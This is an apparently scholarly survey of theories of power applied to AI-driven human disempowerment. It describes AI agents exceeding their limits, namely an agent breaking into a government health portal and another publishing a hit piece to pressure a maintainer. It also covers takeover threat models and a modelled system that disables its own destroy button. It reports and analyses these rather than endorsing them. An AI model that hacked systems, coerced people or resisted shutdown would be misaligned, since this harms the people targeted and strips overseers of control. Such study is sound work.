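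Lazar's two accounts don't quite fit together. The rough test requires that nobody else effectively control the system. The later account requires only that designers and deployers cannot foresee and control the system's decisions, and it allows both them and the system to hold power. The assistant's maker can't predict every letter the assistant will refuse, but can retrain or replace the model. Similarly, a newspaper editor may be unable to predict what a columnist will write but able to dismiss him. The columnist still has some power over the people he writes about, so the later account seems better. But Lazar also says in a footnote that relations between a person and a bot can so far be reduced to relations between people. It is hard to see how that could be true if the models already exercise power themselves.

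### Agents that act with little direction

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, distinguish *task-autonomy*, the ability to complete a task without direct instruction or oversight, from *role-autonomy*, the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing the tasks. They wrote about agents that have plenty of task-autonomy but little role-autonomy, and that people would still have to start or oversee. Two incidents in 2026 test whether those people still hold power.

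The first took place in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached files that were not public, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Such a task would not normally include a break-in, so the agent probably chose that step itself. Kobie (2026) writes in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI to* that the prime minister criticised the company and that officials were furious it had taken months to disclose the incident.

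Having to answer for the break-in does not prove that OpenAI held the power, since a dog's owner also has to answer for a bite. By Lazar's rough test, we need to know whether OpenAI could have stopped the agent. If it could have, it had effective control but did not use it. If nobody at the company could have noticed until the agent had finished, its control over that step was weak.

The second incident began in February, when an account called MJ Rathbun, apparently an AI agent, offered a small change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down. Willison (2026) noted that the agent was autonomous enough to respond with a link to a blog post criticising Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) says the post was an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

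If the post had no chance of changing his mind, the agent had no power over that decision by Dahl's measure. But Lazar also counts making someone's life worse as power, and a post like this could do that even if the code was never accepted.

At first, nobody claimed responsibility for the agent, which was still running, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. An anonymous operator later came forward. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's post, says the operator had supervised the agent very little and used language models from several providers. The operator could presumably have switched the agent off, so by Lazar's rough test the operator held the power. A single provider might have had less control, since the agent could perhaps have carried on with another provider's model.

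404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* is more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent. It notes that a lot of the apparent AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, came from humans posing as AI. If a person wrote the post about Shambaugh, the case is not evidence either way on whether AI systems can hold power.

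The operator may have exercised power even without wanting the post. Abizadeh argues that business "disrupters" who act just to see what happens can exercise power over results they didn't specifically want, provided they favour having an effect and act for that reason. An operator who ran an agent to see what it would do might fit this description. An operator who wanted only to improve some software probably wouldn't, but would still have had the power to use the agent against Shambaugh.

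### Losses without a culprit

In both incidents there was someone to question, but with other losses there may be no one. Lazar thinks that only agents ultimately exercise power, so he does not count social structures as holders of it. He accepts that the word "power" arguably fits them, but he thinks other concepts can describe how they distribute advantages.

In their dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?*, the political theorist Clarissa Hayward disagrees with Lukes on this question. The title alludes to John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who is about to knock down his house. The driver says that his orders came from the bank, that the bank takes orders from the East, and that perhaps there is nobody to shoot. The baker gets much the same answer from her branch manager.

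Lukes argues that agents have power only when they could act otherwise. If circumstances leave them no choice, they are just passing on pressure from elsewhere. He therefore treats a housing shortage as structural where it results from uncoordinated choices, and as a matter of power where somebody could remedy it, even if they didn't cause it.

Hayward takes up the same example. In its first few decades, the Federal Housing Administration, an American agency that insures mortgages, insured close to a third of new housing, but less than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Lukes can easily find power there. By 2008, no government agency discriminated in this way, but homeowners protecting the value of their houses still helped keep the pattern going. Hayward thinks students of power should still study this pattern as power. She cares whether a constraint on freedom is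 social in origin, significant, unequal and open to change.

Lukes worries that powerful people will use structure as an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials explained their slow response by citing constitutional limits on sending troops, but Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. Hayward accepts that talk of structure can let people escape blame, but replies that restricting "power" to cases with a culprit creates the opposite problem, because everyone who helps keep a bad arrangement going can then say it is nobody's doing. She follows the philosopher Iris Young in holding that people can share political responsibility for an outcome they produce together, even if none of them is at fault.

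The disagreement is partly about the word "power", since Lukes also thinks people should challenge unjust structures. But it affects how an analyst works. An analyst who follows Lukes will keep asking whether the bank's directors could have acted differently, which is useful if they could have, while one who follows Hayward will continue the analysis even if the directors had no alternative.

### Abizadeh on power through position

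In his December 2025 article, Abizadeh looks for agents who have power because of their position, even when they do nothing, and sets aside the power of structures themselves. In one of his cases, a mafia godfather's henchmen kill a police officer who is building a case against him. The godfather gave no order and didn't know about the threat, but his henchmen knew what he would want. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, where the agent obtains an outcome without acting. It is *structural* when the agent has it because of a social position.

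To distinguish this power from benefit, he asks whether the outcome would have changed if the agent had wanted something else. Someone may get clean water all her life from a system that needs no maintenance. If she came to prefer kombucha, the system would still supply water, so she benefits from it without having this kind of power. The godfather has it, because his henchmen would have spared the officer if they had thought he preferred that. The owner of a giant corporation whose possible departure keeps taxes low also has it, though Dowding might call him systematically lucky.

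Abizadeh's most controversial case is a small business owner whose family ties keep him from moving away. The government keeps taxes low because other owners would leave if it raised them, so his own wish for low taxes doesn't help cause the result. If owners came to need educated workers and wanted higher taxes to pay for schools, he would want the same, and the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh concludes that the small owner has power. This seems to go too far. If the small owner alone changed his mind, even because of a bribe, taxes would stay the same, and he has no power by Dowding's test either.

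Suppose ministers never propose a right to human review of AI loan decisions because they expect the banks to dislike it, although no bank has lobbied or threatened them. Suppose also that ministers would introduce the right if the banks came to want it, perhaps to win back customers. On Abizadeh's account, the banks then have structural power over whether the baker gets a review.

Abizadeh also separates power from blame more than Lukes does. He thinks people with structural power may owe others an explanation or help in preventing harm, even if the state should not punish them, since they made no choice.

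### A drift that many actors cause together

Suppose that what happened at the baker's bank happens everywhere over fifteen years. Each bank replaces its loan officers because its rivals have lower costs, and customers choose whichever bank answers fastest. Councils automate licence appeals to clear their backlogs. Every bank would rather keep a few people who can listen to an argument, but none can afford to be the only one that does. In the end, hardly any small business can get a person to reconsider a refusal. The gradual disempowerment thesis is about changes like these.

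On a strict relational view, every case of power-over requires an identifiable holder, and this drift may not have one. Each bank can still refuse a loan, so it has power over its applicants. But no single bank could have prevented the drift, and it would have happened without any one of them. Nobody set out to constrain small businesses, so Dowding's social power and Wartenberg's strategic constraint don't apply either. Even by Abizadeh's test, there is no holder if competition would have produced the same result whatever the banks preferred.

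Lukes would look for people who could have made a difference, separately or in alliance, such as legislators. If he found them, he would call them powerful for having failed to act. But if legislators came to depend on the same systems and could no longer change them, nobody could act otherwise. On Lukes's account, nobody would then be powerful, even though this is when people would have lost the most control. Hayward could speak of power for as long as change was possible. But if the loss affected everyone equally, including bankers, it would not meet her condition that the constraint be unequal.

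This case is easier for the ability view. An analyst can record that small businesses can no longer get a refusal reconsidered, without finding anyone who took that ability away. But to help them get it back, the analyst would have to return to relationships and ask who could still reverse the change. If the banks could reverse it only by acting together, small businesses would do better to press for a rule that binds every bank than to argue with any one of them.

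## Deciding which loss of human power is at issue

Suppose banks everywhere have replaced their loan officers with software, and nobody in particular is to blame. We can still ask what small businesses have lost. They may have to accept whatever terms a bank sets, find it harder to make a living, or have no say in how lending works. These losses can occur separately. A thriving bakery may have no say in how lending works, and a bakery that no bank will deal with may be free of every bank's power and still go bankrupt.

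The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses of human power, which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He is writing about *AI takeover*, in which AI systems actively seize power, but his distinctions also help with less dramatic cases.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales defines *domination* as being under someone's illegitimate power. He adds "illegitimate" because power-over does not always disempower people, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the role to improve their skills and further their careers. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that this disempowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study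 of conversations with AI models, makes a similar point about a doctor, who controls much of what patients know about their own health but disempowers them only by acting against what the patients consider their best interest.

Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate. He suggests that it matters whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. By that test, the company that rents Ilse her assistant may already dominate her, because it can close her account without giving a reason. On the view he takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, it makes no difference that the company has never done so.

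Bales thinks that if AI systems came to run armies and economies, they would probably dominate people in this potential sense. He therefore focuses on whether they would actually use their power. This suits his question, but an analyst judging today's AI companies should keep the potential sense, because otherwise Ilse's position would look the same as Nora's until her account closed.

*Incapacitation* is a loss of power-to, which Bales defines as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. He singles out the abilities people need to build a flourishing life, such as being able to get food and shelter and to form relationships. The baker is hardly incapacitated if the assistant refuses to draft some of her letters, but she may be if she loses the bakery and can find no other way to earn a living.

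*Disenfranchisement* occurs when humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts any human influence, including a dictator's. If five executives used AI to run the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in his sense, though nearly everyone alive would have no say. An analyst therefore usually needs a version that applies to smaller groups, such as bank customers or the citizens of one country. Bales notes that we could also describe disenfranchisement as a loss of power-over and power-to at the level of society, and that it resembles a loss of power-with.

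### Why AI's gain need not be people's loss

There is a quick argument that people will lose power to AI:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So other parties will lose power, and people will probably be among them.

Bales rejects this argument because "power" means different things in the two premises. Premise 1 is plausible for domination, since dominating requires somebody to dominate, but it is false for power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover can do more too.

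Premise 2, however, is about power-to. People expect AI systems to seek power because of the *instrumental convergence thesis*: money, technology and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. This thesis is about what a system can achieve, not directly about whom it can command. If we read "power" as power-to throughout, premise 1 is false. If we read it as power-over throughout, nobody has yet given a reason to believe premise 2. If we switch between the two, the conclusion doesn't follow.

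Even if power-over is a kind of power-to, as the ability view holds, a party can gain power-to without gaining power-over, just as someone can draw a rectangle without drawing a square. The objection to the argument therefore holds on either view of power, and an analyst can accept it without settling whether power-over reduces to power-to.

Allen's example of the coach further weakens premise 1. Bales says that power-over has a "dual nature", so that one side's gain is the other's loss, but his own example shows that this holds only for illegitimate power-over. To show that AI will disempower people by gaining power over them, one must also show that this power will be illegitimate.

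Bales also avoids calling power "zero-sum", because gains and losses can sum to zero only if we can measure them in the same unit. Dahl had difficulty comparing a professor's power with that of the New Haven police, which suggests that such a unit would be hard to find.

### If AI systems had a use for people, or a reason to fear them

Bales thinks two better arguments are available. One shows how AI systems that seek power-to might come to seek power-over as well. People could do useful work for an AI system, but they could also switch it off or build a rival to it. A system pursuing some goal might therefore seek to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering.

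This argument works only if AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has no reason to. Bales calls this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". A system above it might do all its own work and have nothing to fear from people, so it would gain little by controlling them. If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through this zone at some point. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them.

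The zone probably exists, since capabilities can be uneven, as Bales allows. A system might be far better than people at finance and persuasion but unable to repair a bread oven. It could then be able to control people and still have a use for their work.

The argument is also strongest if force is more profitable than trade. Countries sometimes take the products of other countries' labour by war, but they often do better by buying them, because war is expensive even for the winner. An AI system might similarly do better to pay people wages than to attack them, because an attack would risk retaliation. People would have AI systems of their own to help them, and if several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some of them against the others.

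Bales accepts that trade can give one side power over the other. He mentions critics who say this about the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative. The baker's case suggests that such power matters more than he acknowledges, since the company behind her assistant can steer her choices without threatening her. So if trade is more advantageous than force, we have less reason to expect violence, but not much less reason to expect domination.

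Whether such trade counts as domination depends on which test we use. On one view that Allen discusses, A dominates B unless A uses its power in order to benefit B. On another, A does not dominate B as long as B in fact benefits. An AI system that hired the baker at a good wage for its own purposes would dominate her on the first view but perhaps not on the second. Bales leans towards the first view, which seems too strict because ordinary employers also hire people for their own purposes. It would be more useful to ask whether she could refuse the work, or leave, without losing her livelihood.

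How much people would lose besides their independence depends on the AI systems' goals. Bales compares two goals that a stock-trading system might have. The narrow goal is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The broad goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system that pursued the broad goal single-mindedly might extract as much work from people as it could and treat even slight interference as a threat. It would also have a reason to steer civilisation as a whole. A system with the narrow goal would gain little from any of this, so domination is much more likely to bring incapacitation and disenfranchisement if the systems' goals are broad.

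### How AI could sideline people without controlling them

Bales's other argument does not depend on power-over. AI systems might take resources people need, or use their power-to in ways that make the world a worse place for people to live. He quotes the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons forests changes the conditions of life for others, including later generations.

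Suppose that AI systems buy so much electricity that the price triples and the baker can no longer afford to run her oven. Nobody has told her to close. The systems may not know she exists, and they would gain nothing by controlling her, since they don't want her labour and she is no danger to them. Under Dahl's definition, being able to outbid her doesn't in itself give them power over her, unless closing the shop counts as something they "get" her to do. Lazar would be more willing to call this power, because his account includes making someone's life worse.

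This argument doesn't need a Goldilocks zone, because AI systems could push people aside whether or not people were useful to them. But it still depends on how many resources the systems' goals require. Modest goals may leave plenty for people. If a few systems have goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, people could end up without the means to live. Many systems with modest goals might have the same effect, because their small demands could add up. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside.

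In the simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an AI assistant that helped one person often left a bystander with less power as a side effect.

AI could also disenfranchise people who continue to live well. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take those of the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. They might leave Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that would make an attack not worth the losses. People would run their own affairs but influence almost nothing else in the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, since people could still flourish. Either way, the case shows that people can lose influence over the course of events without anyone gaining power over them.

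In his conclusion, Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity, including that some AI systems will have broad goals and that people will voluntarily give them a lot of power. The case for disempowerment doesn't need all ten, but it is strong only if the more extreme ones hold, and in 2024 he considered the arguments for those claims speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since then. That supports the claim that some systems will be better than people at many relevant tasks, but it doesn't show that their goals will be broad or that using force will be advantageous.

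### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. It says that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. The paper argues that this dependence matters more, although it is harder to notice because it has never been absent.

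In the economy, people get what they want largely because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people no longer earn that money. Firms would have reasons to switch because AI systems are easy to copy, can run around the clock, and involve fewer rules and taxes than employees. A firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to rivals that didn't. And if people expect AI to take over a job, such as assessing loans, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the change more likely.

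States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for ordinary compliance with the law. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason not to provoke their families. Police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. Such states have often been less responsive to what their citizens want, though not always. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

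Culture has also depended on people, because an idea could survive only if people passed it on. This limited how much harm an idea could do, since a belief that ruined every community holding it would tend to die out with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit weakens.

These institutions may not keep each other in check. For example, a government could solve an economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This would give the state more power over its citizens.

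Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence compared with AI systems, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people may be unable to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be rich, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions | People can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy |
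| Culture | Human art flourishes but becomes marginal | Culture develops mainly among AI systems, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it |
| State | People still vote, but their votes hardly affect what the state does | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat and governs by laws they can't understand |

In Bales's scheme, relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation, and a state that no longer needs its citizens could also dominate them. But domination can begin earlier, while people are still comfortable. Someone living on a generous state payment may be under the state's power if officials could stop the payment for any reason.

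The two accounts also explain the losses differently. Bales mostly asks what AI systems with goals of their own would do to people. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on AI having such goals, because the pressure comes from firms, governments and individuals who each have a reason to rely on AI. Bales sets aside cumulative cases like this, which are closer to what happened at the baker's bank.

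Relative disempowerment can mislead as a measure of control, because people can make a small share of decisions and still be able to block the others. A town council decides very little about the buildings in its town, but it may be able to refuse permission for any of them. A falling human share of economic decisions therefore does not prove that people have lost control. An analyst must also show that the remaining human decisions have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Politicians may rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is and how to change it, and a state that can predict protests may no longer need to respond to them.

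### Control as setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think that most writing about losing control to AI does not define control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". A *goal* is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. The *entity* that sets the goal may be a person, a company or all of humanity, and a *system* is whatever the entity uses to achieve the goal.

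This definition doesn't require control *over* anything in particular. A farmer with a good harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so Chin and colleagues think we should ask whether people can get what they care about, such as food or friendship, before asking whether they can constrain an AI model. They also distinguish being in control generally from being in control of a particular goal. An entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and some system available to the entity can reliably achieve it. The baker is in control of getting her accounts done, but no longer of getting a refused loan reconsidered, because no system available to her would reliably do it.

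Chin and colleagues say that being in control has four requirements:

- The entity can set goals and *re-set* them when circumstances change.
- Its system has a working *control loop*: it senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts, over and over.
- The system has *requisite variety*, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter but not a blizzard lacks it.
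- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its deliveries if a driver decides to steal the parcels.

People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a court receives too much AI-generated fake evidence, the judges may be unable to decide cases properly, even though no AI system is deciding them. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, just as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep.

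This is clearly an ability view, since Chin and colleagues define control as an ability to bring about outcomes and mention no other agent in the definition. They exclude foregone conclusions, much as Barry separates luck from decisiveness. Nobody controls the sunrise, however much they want it, because it will happen anyway. Other people appear in the account as conditions of the ability. The delivery company needs its drivers' goals to fit its own, and it uses bonuses and rules to achieve this. Dowding would call this social power.

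The definition again has trouble distinguishing Ilse from Nora. If the company is very unlikely to close Ilse's account, she can reliably get her accounts done, so she is as much in control of that goal as Nora is. An analyst could count the company's possible decision as a disturbance that Ilse's system must withstand, like a blizzard, but this would treat the company's power to close her account at will as only a risk. Chin and colleagues say that the ideas of Bales and of Kulveit and colleagues are similar to their own concept of loss of control. That is right about incapacitation but less so about domination, since someone can reliably get what they want for years under a master who happens to be kind.

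The definition also has trouble with goals that somebody else has shaped. Chin and colleagues count radicalisation by online content as a loss of control when the person's new goals no longer serve their higher-level ones. But if an AI system changed what a person wanted most, there would be no higher-level goal to judge the change against. For humanity as a whole, they worry that goals may drift away from the ideals people would actually choose. This standard is close to Lukes's appeal to what people would want if they could choose freely, and it faces the same problem of evidence.

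The requirement that people can re-set their goals means that, in many practical cases, they still need some control over AI systems. Suppose that AI systems run the food supply and deliver excellent meals whatever anyone does. By this definition, people no longer control whether they eat. To regain control, they would have to be able to get something different if they wanted it, either by changing what the systems do or by feeding themselves without them. Like the shepherd, they wouldn't need to control each system in detail.

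### Prosperous people who cannot change their arrangements

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish *permanent human disempowerment* from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. People who are permanently disempowered may survive and prosper, but they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. By influence, Sienicki and Sienicki mean a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This is close to human control in the sense of being able to set, change and stop what consequential systems do, and it does not require anyone to supervise every decision.

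Handing decisions to AI is therefore not enough to count as disempowerment, because people often delegate and usually keep some way of taking the task back. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible sequence in which people first transfer important decisions to AI systems, then lose the ability to influence those decisions, and finally lose every realistic means of regaining it. Each delegation might be sensible on its own. Officials might keep their formal authority throughout, so a constitution or an organisation chart would not show the loss.

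In a hypothetical country forty years from now, everyone is well off, loans are cheap, and the software that grants them rarely makes a mistake. Parliament passes a law giving every applicant the right to a human decision. It has the authority to do so, but the law changes nothing, because no bank employs anyone who can judge a loan, the software is too complicated for the regulator to alter, and switching it off would stop payments across the country.

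These people are disenfranchised with respect to lending, though Sienicki and Sienicki would not yet call the loss permanent. The country could train loan officers again and build simpler software, which might take ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. To call the loss permanent, an analyst would have to explain why even the ten-year plan would fail, perhaps because no government could run the payment system without the software during the attempt.

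Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish two quantities. *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing their influence permanently, given that a hazardous process is under way. A country that handed its power grid to software for an emergency, but kept the engineers who could take it back, might have a low *H* and a high *Q*. It might have a high *H* and a low *Q* if its last engineers were about to retire and nobody was training new ones. *H* has no calibrated scale. It also does not show how influence is divided among people, so a country in which one minister can change everything might score as high as one in which voters can.

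### Which losses can occur while abilities rise

In the table, "shared power-to" means what people can bring about together, including their power over institutions.

| Kind of loss | Loss of power-to, subjection to power-over, or both | Can it occur while individual abilities rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Subjection to power-over | Yes: Ilse gains abilities from the company that could dominate her |
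| Incapacitation | Loss of power-to, sometimes caused by power-over | Only if the abilities that rise are not the ones people need for a good life |
| Disenfranchisement | Loss of shared power-to | Yes |
| Relative disempowerment | Loss of shared power-to, and both if people come to depend on a state or company they can't influence | Yes |
| Absolute disempowerment | Loss of power-to, and both if a state or company also controls people | Only for less important abilities, such as access to cheap entertainment |
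| Loss of control over a goal | Loss of power-to | Yes, if the abilities that rise serve other goals |
| Permanent disempowerment | Loss of shared power-to, with no realistic way to regain it | Yes |

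## Measuring whether people gain or lose power: what current measures record

Most kinds of disempowerment can happen while individual abilities rise, so a measure of abilities alone could go up while people lose control. To measure AI's effect on human power, some researchers have written formulas that calculate a person's power inside a model of the world, and have so far tried them on toy models. Others have analysed real conversations or interviewed people who use AI every day.

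### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, which requires calculating how much power people have. An earlier version of their measure appeared in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They cite the newest edition of Lukes's book for the idea that being able to attain goals is a key part of power.

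In their model, a *goal* is any set of states of the world that a person might want. The AI system doesn't try to work out what the person actually wants. It goes through all the goals the person could have and estimates how well they would do with each. Heitzig and Potham call the result *goal-attainment capability*, or C. It is the chance that the person reaches the goal, with a small discount for each step they have to wait. If *s* is the present state of the world and *s′* the next one, then

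C(s) = 1 if the goal already holds in s, and otherwise C(s) = γ × E[C(s′)].

E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. If everything ends before the person reaches the goal, C is zero.

A person's *individual power*, I, combines these capabilities across all their possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals that the person can reach reliably count for more than unlikely ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. They derive the formula from axioms, one of which is that a person's power across two unrelated matters should equal the sum of their power in each.

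Suppose a baker can choose among four kinds of flour and is sure to get whichever she picks. If we ignore the discount, each C is 1, the sum is 4, and her power is log₂ 4, or two bits. In general, someone who can choose among k goals and is certain to attain whichever they choose has log₂ k bits, so each doubling of the options adds one bit. If the baker could choose among four kinds but got the one she ordered only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5², which is 1, and she would have zero bits. She would have more power, one bit, with two kinds that always arrived.

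The measure also distinguishes power from luck. If the outcome is the same whatever a person does, the sum is 1 and they have zero bits of power, even if it is the outcome they want.

The measure can therefore record some losses of control. Suppose, to simplify, that a year ago the baker could get a refused loan approved by arguing or leave it refused by keeping quiet. That choice gave her one bit of power. If the software now refuses her whatever she does, she has lost that bit. But suppose also that she had no website a year ago, and her assistant can now build one in any of 64 colour schemes, which is worth six bits. Because the measure adds up power in unrelated matters, her total has risen from one bit to six, which hides her loss of influence over the loan.

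Heitzig and Potham note that a list of goals can distort the result if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so the analyst wouldn't have to draw up a list. But that wouldn't make the loan count for more than the colour schemes. An analyst who wants the measure to reflect Lukes's point that some abilities matter far more than others still has to supply the weights.

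### Help that counts in full

To calculate C, an analyst has to assume something about how everyone else will behave. For other people, Heitzig and Potham average over all the goals those people might have, which resembles Dowding's test of varying their preferences, but they take the AI system's policy as given.

As a result, the system's help counts in full. A baker who can reach eight outcomes with the system's help, but only two without it, scores three bits as long as the system keeps helping, the same as a baker who can reach all eight by herself. If there were a one per cent chance that the system would withhold its help, the first baker's score would fall only to about 2.98 bits.

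The analyst's model of the company determines whether Ilse, who rents her assistant, scores lower than Nora, who runs her own. If the model counts the company's managers among the other people, Ilse scores lower because some of the goals they might have involve closing her account. If it treats the company and its assistant as one AI system that keeps serving Ilse, the two bakers get the same score.

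### A system that disables its own off switch

Heitzig and Potham also work out how an AI system would behave if it tried to increase human power by this measure. Much of the behaviour is attractive. The system would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the person had made a mistake. It would limit the options it offers, because people with too many options start to choose badly. It would also make binding commitments about what it will do, so that people can plan.

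In another example, the person may have two buttons, one that pauses the system and one that destroys it, and the system can enable or disable each. Each enabled button adds one bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to press it. But the person also has more power while the system is running, because it helps them.

For most settings, the system leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently and a pause only interrupts it. In a simulation where the system's help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, it allowed pausing if it expected the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven. It disabled the destroy button unless it expected the person to almost never press it.

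In Heitzig and Potham's approximation for large amounts of power, the system prefers a working pause button to no buttons only while the chance of a pause, multiplied by the number of bits its help adds, stays below about one. The chance of a pause can be up to about one in ten if the system's help adds ten bits, but only about one in fifty if it adds fifty. So the more people's abilities depend on the system, the less often they can pause it before it takes the button away.

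The measure counts the missing destroy button as a loss of one bit, which the system accepts to avoid the risk of a larger, permanent loss. But if human control includes the ability to stop consequential systems, people have lost some of that control even though their long-term score has gone up.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such a system resists destruction only when resisting increases total human power by their measure, so the behaviour isn't clearly undesirable. People sometimes have good reasons to put an off switch out of reach, as when a hospital keeps visitors from switching off a ventilator. But the hospital's staff decide where that switch goes and can move it back, whereas here the system decides. Their defence also depends on the measure counting everything that matters about power. Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss some subtle aspects, which is one reason they don't want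 a system to maximise it fully.

Some of those aspects concern people's relations with the system and with each other. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI system might gain more power than it gives the person it helps. For instance, if it does research for her, it may be the only one able to understand some of the findings. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if her power also rises. Hobbes would have thought it a problem, at least if the two could ever come into conflict, because he counted only the excess of one party's power over another's. Heitzig and Potham also say that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. People could then attain more goals, but the system would control some of what they believed.

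Heitzig and Potham did not investigate how much people can influence each other's power. In their measure, a person who could command everyone else would just have more goals within reach. Other people's scores would fall only as far as averaging over that person's possible goals lowered their chances of reaching their own. How well this works is not yet known.

These measures give the most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting, no gain to three other people, however large, can make up for taking away one person's last bit of power. This would make it hard for gains in a few people's power to hide severe losses for a few others.

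The measure is less helpful for detecting disenfranchisement. A single voter can hardly change the law on lending, so if voters as a whole lost the ability to change it, each voter's score would barely move. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also calculate the power of groups from the goals their members can attain together. An analyst would need something like that to detect a loss of shared power-to.

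### What a person could guarantee if the AI turned against them

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe a variant of their approach in which the system plans on the assumption that, at any step, it may break down or become corrupted. A corrupted system would try to reduce human power instead of increasing it. They expect the possibility of a breakdown to discourage the system from making people depend on it too much. A system planning this way might have a reason to teach the baker bookkeeping rather than just do her accounts.

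An analyst could use the idea to compare Ilse and Nora by asking how much each could still do if the company turned against her. Suppose each can reach eight outcomes now, but Ilse could reach only two without the company. Ilse would drop from three bits to one, while Nora would stay at three. The variant itself would show a smaller difference, because it assigns the bad case only a small probability. It would also lower Nora's score because the model she relies on might fail, even though no company can take it away from her.

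Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, drops the probability altogether. The setting is an AI system that can only give advice. A number ε, between 0 and 1, stands for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and the person acts on their own judgment the rest of the time. Oberman measures the person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the system says:

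W = max min V.

V is how well things turn out for the person. The system picks the messages that minimize V, and the person picks the plan with the highest worst-case V.

Suppose a baker chooses a flour supplier every month. Three times in ten she does whatever an AI assistant suggests. Otherwise she chooses for herself, always well. The worst possible advice would spoil three choices in ten, so she can guarantee a good choice with a probability of only 0.7, even if the assistant has never given her bad advice. Oberman links this to Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination.

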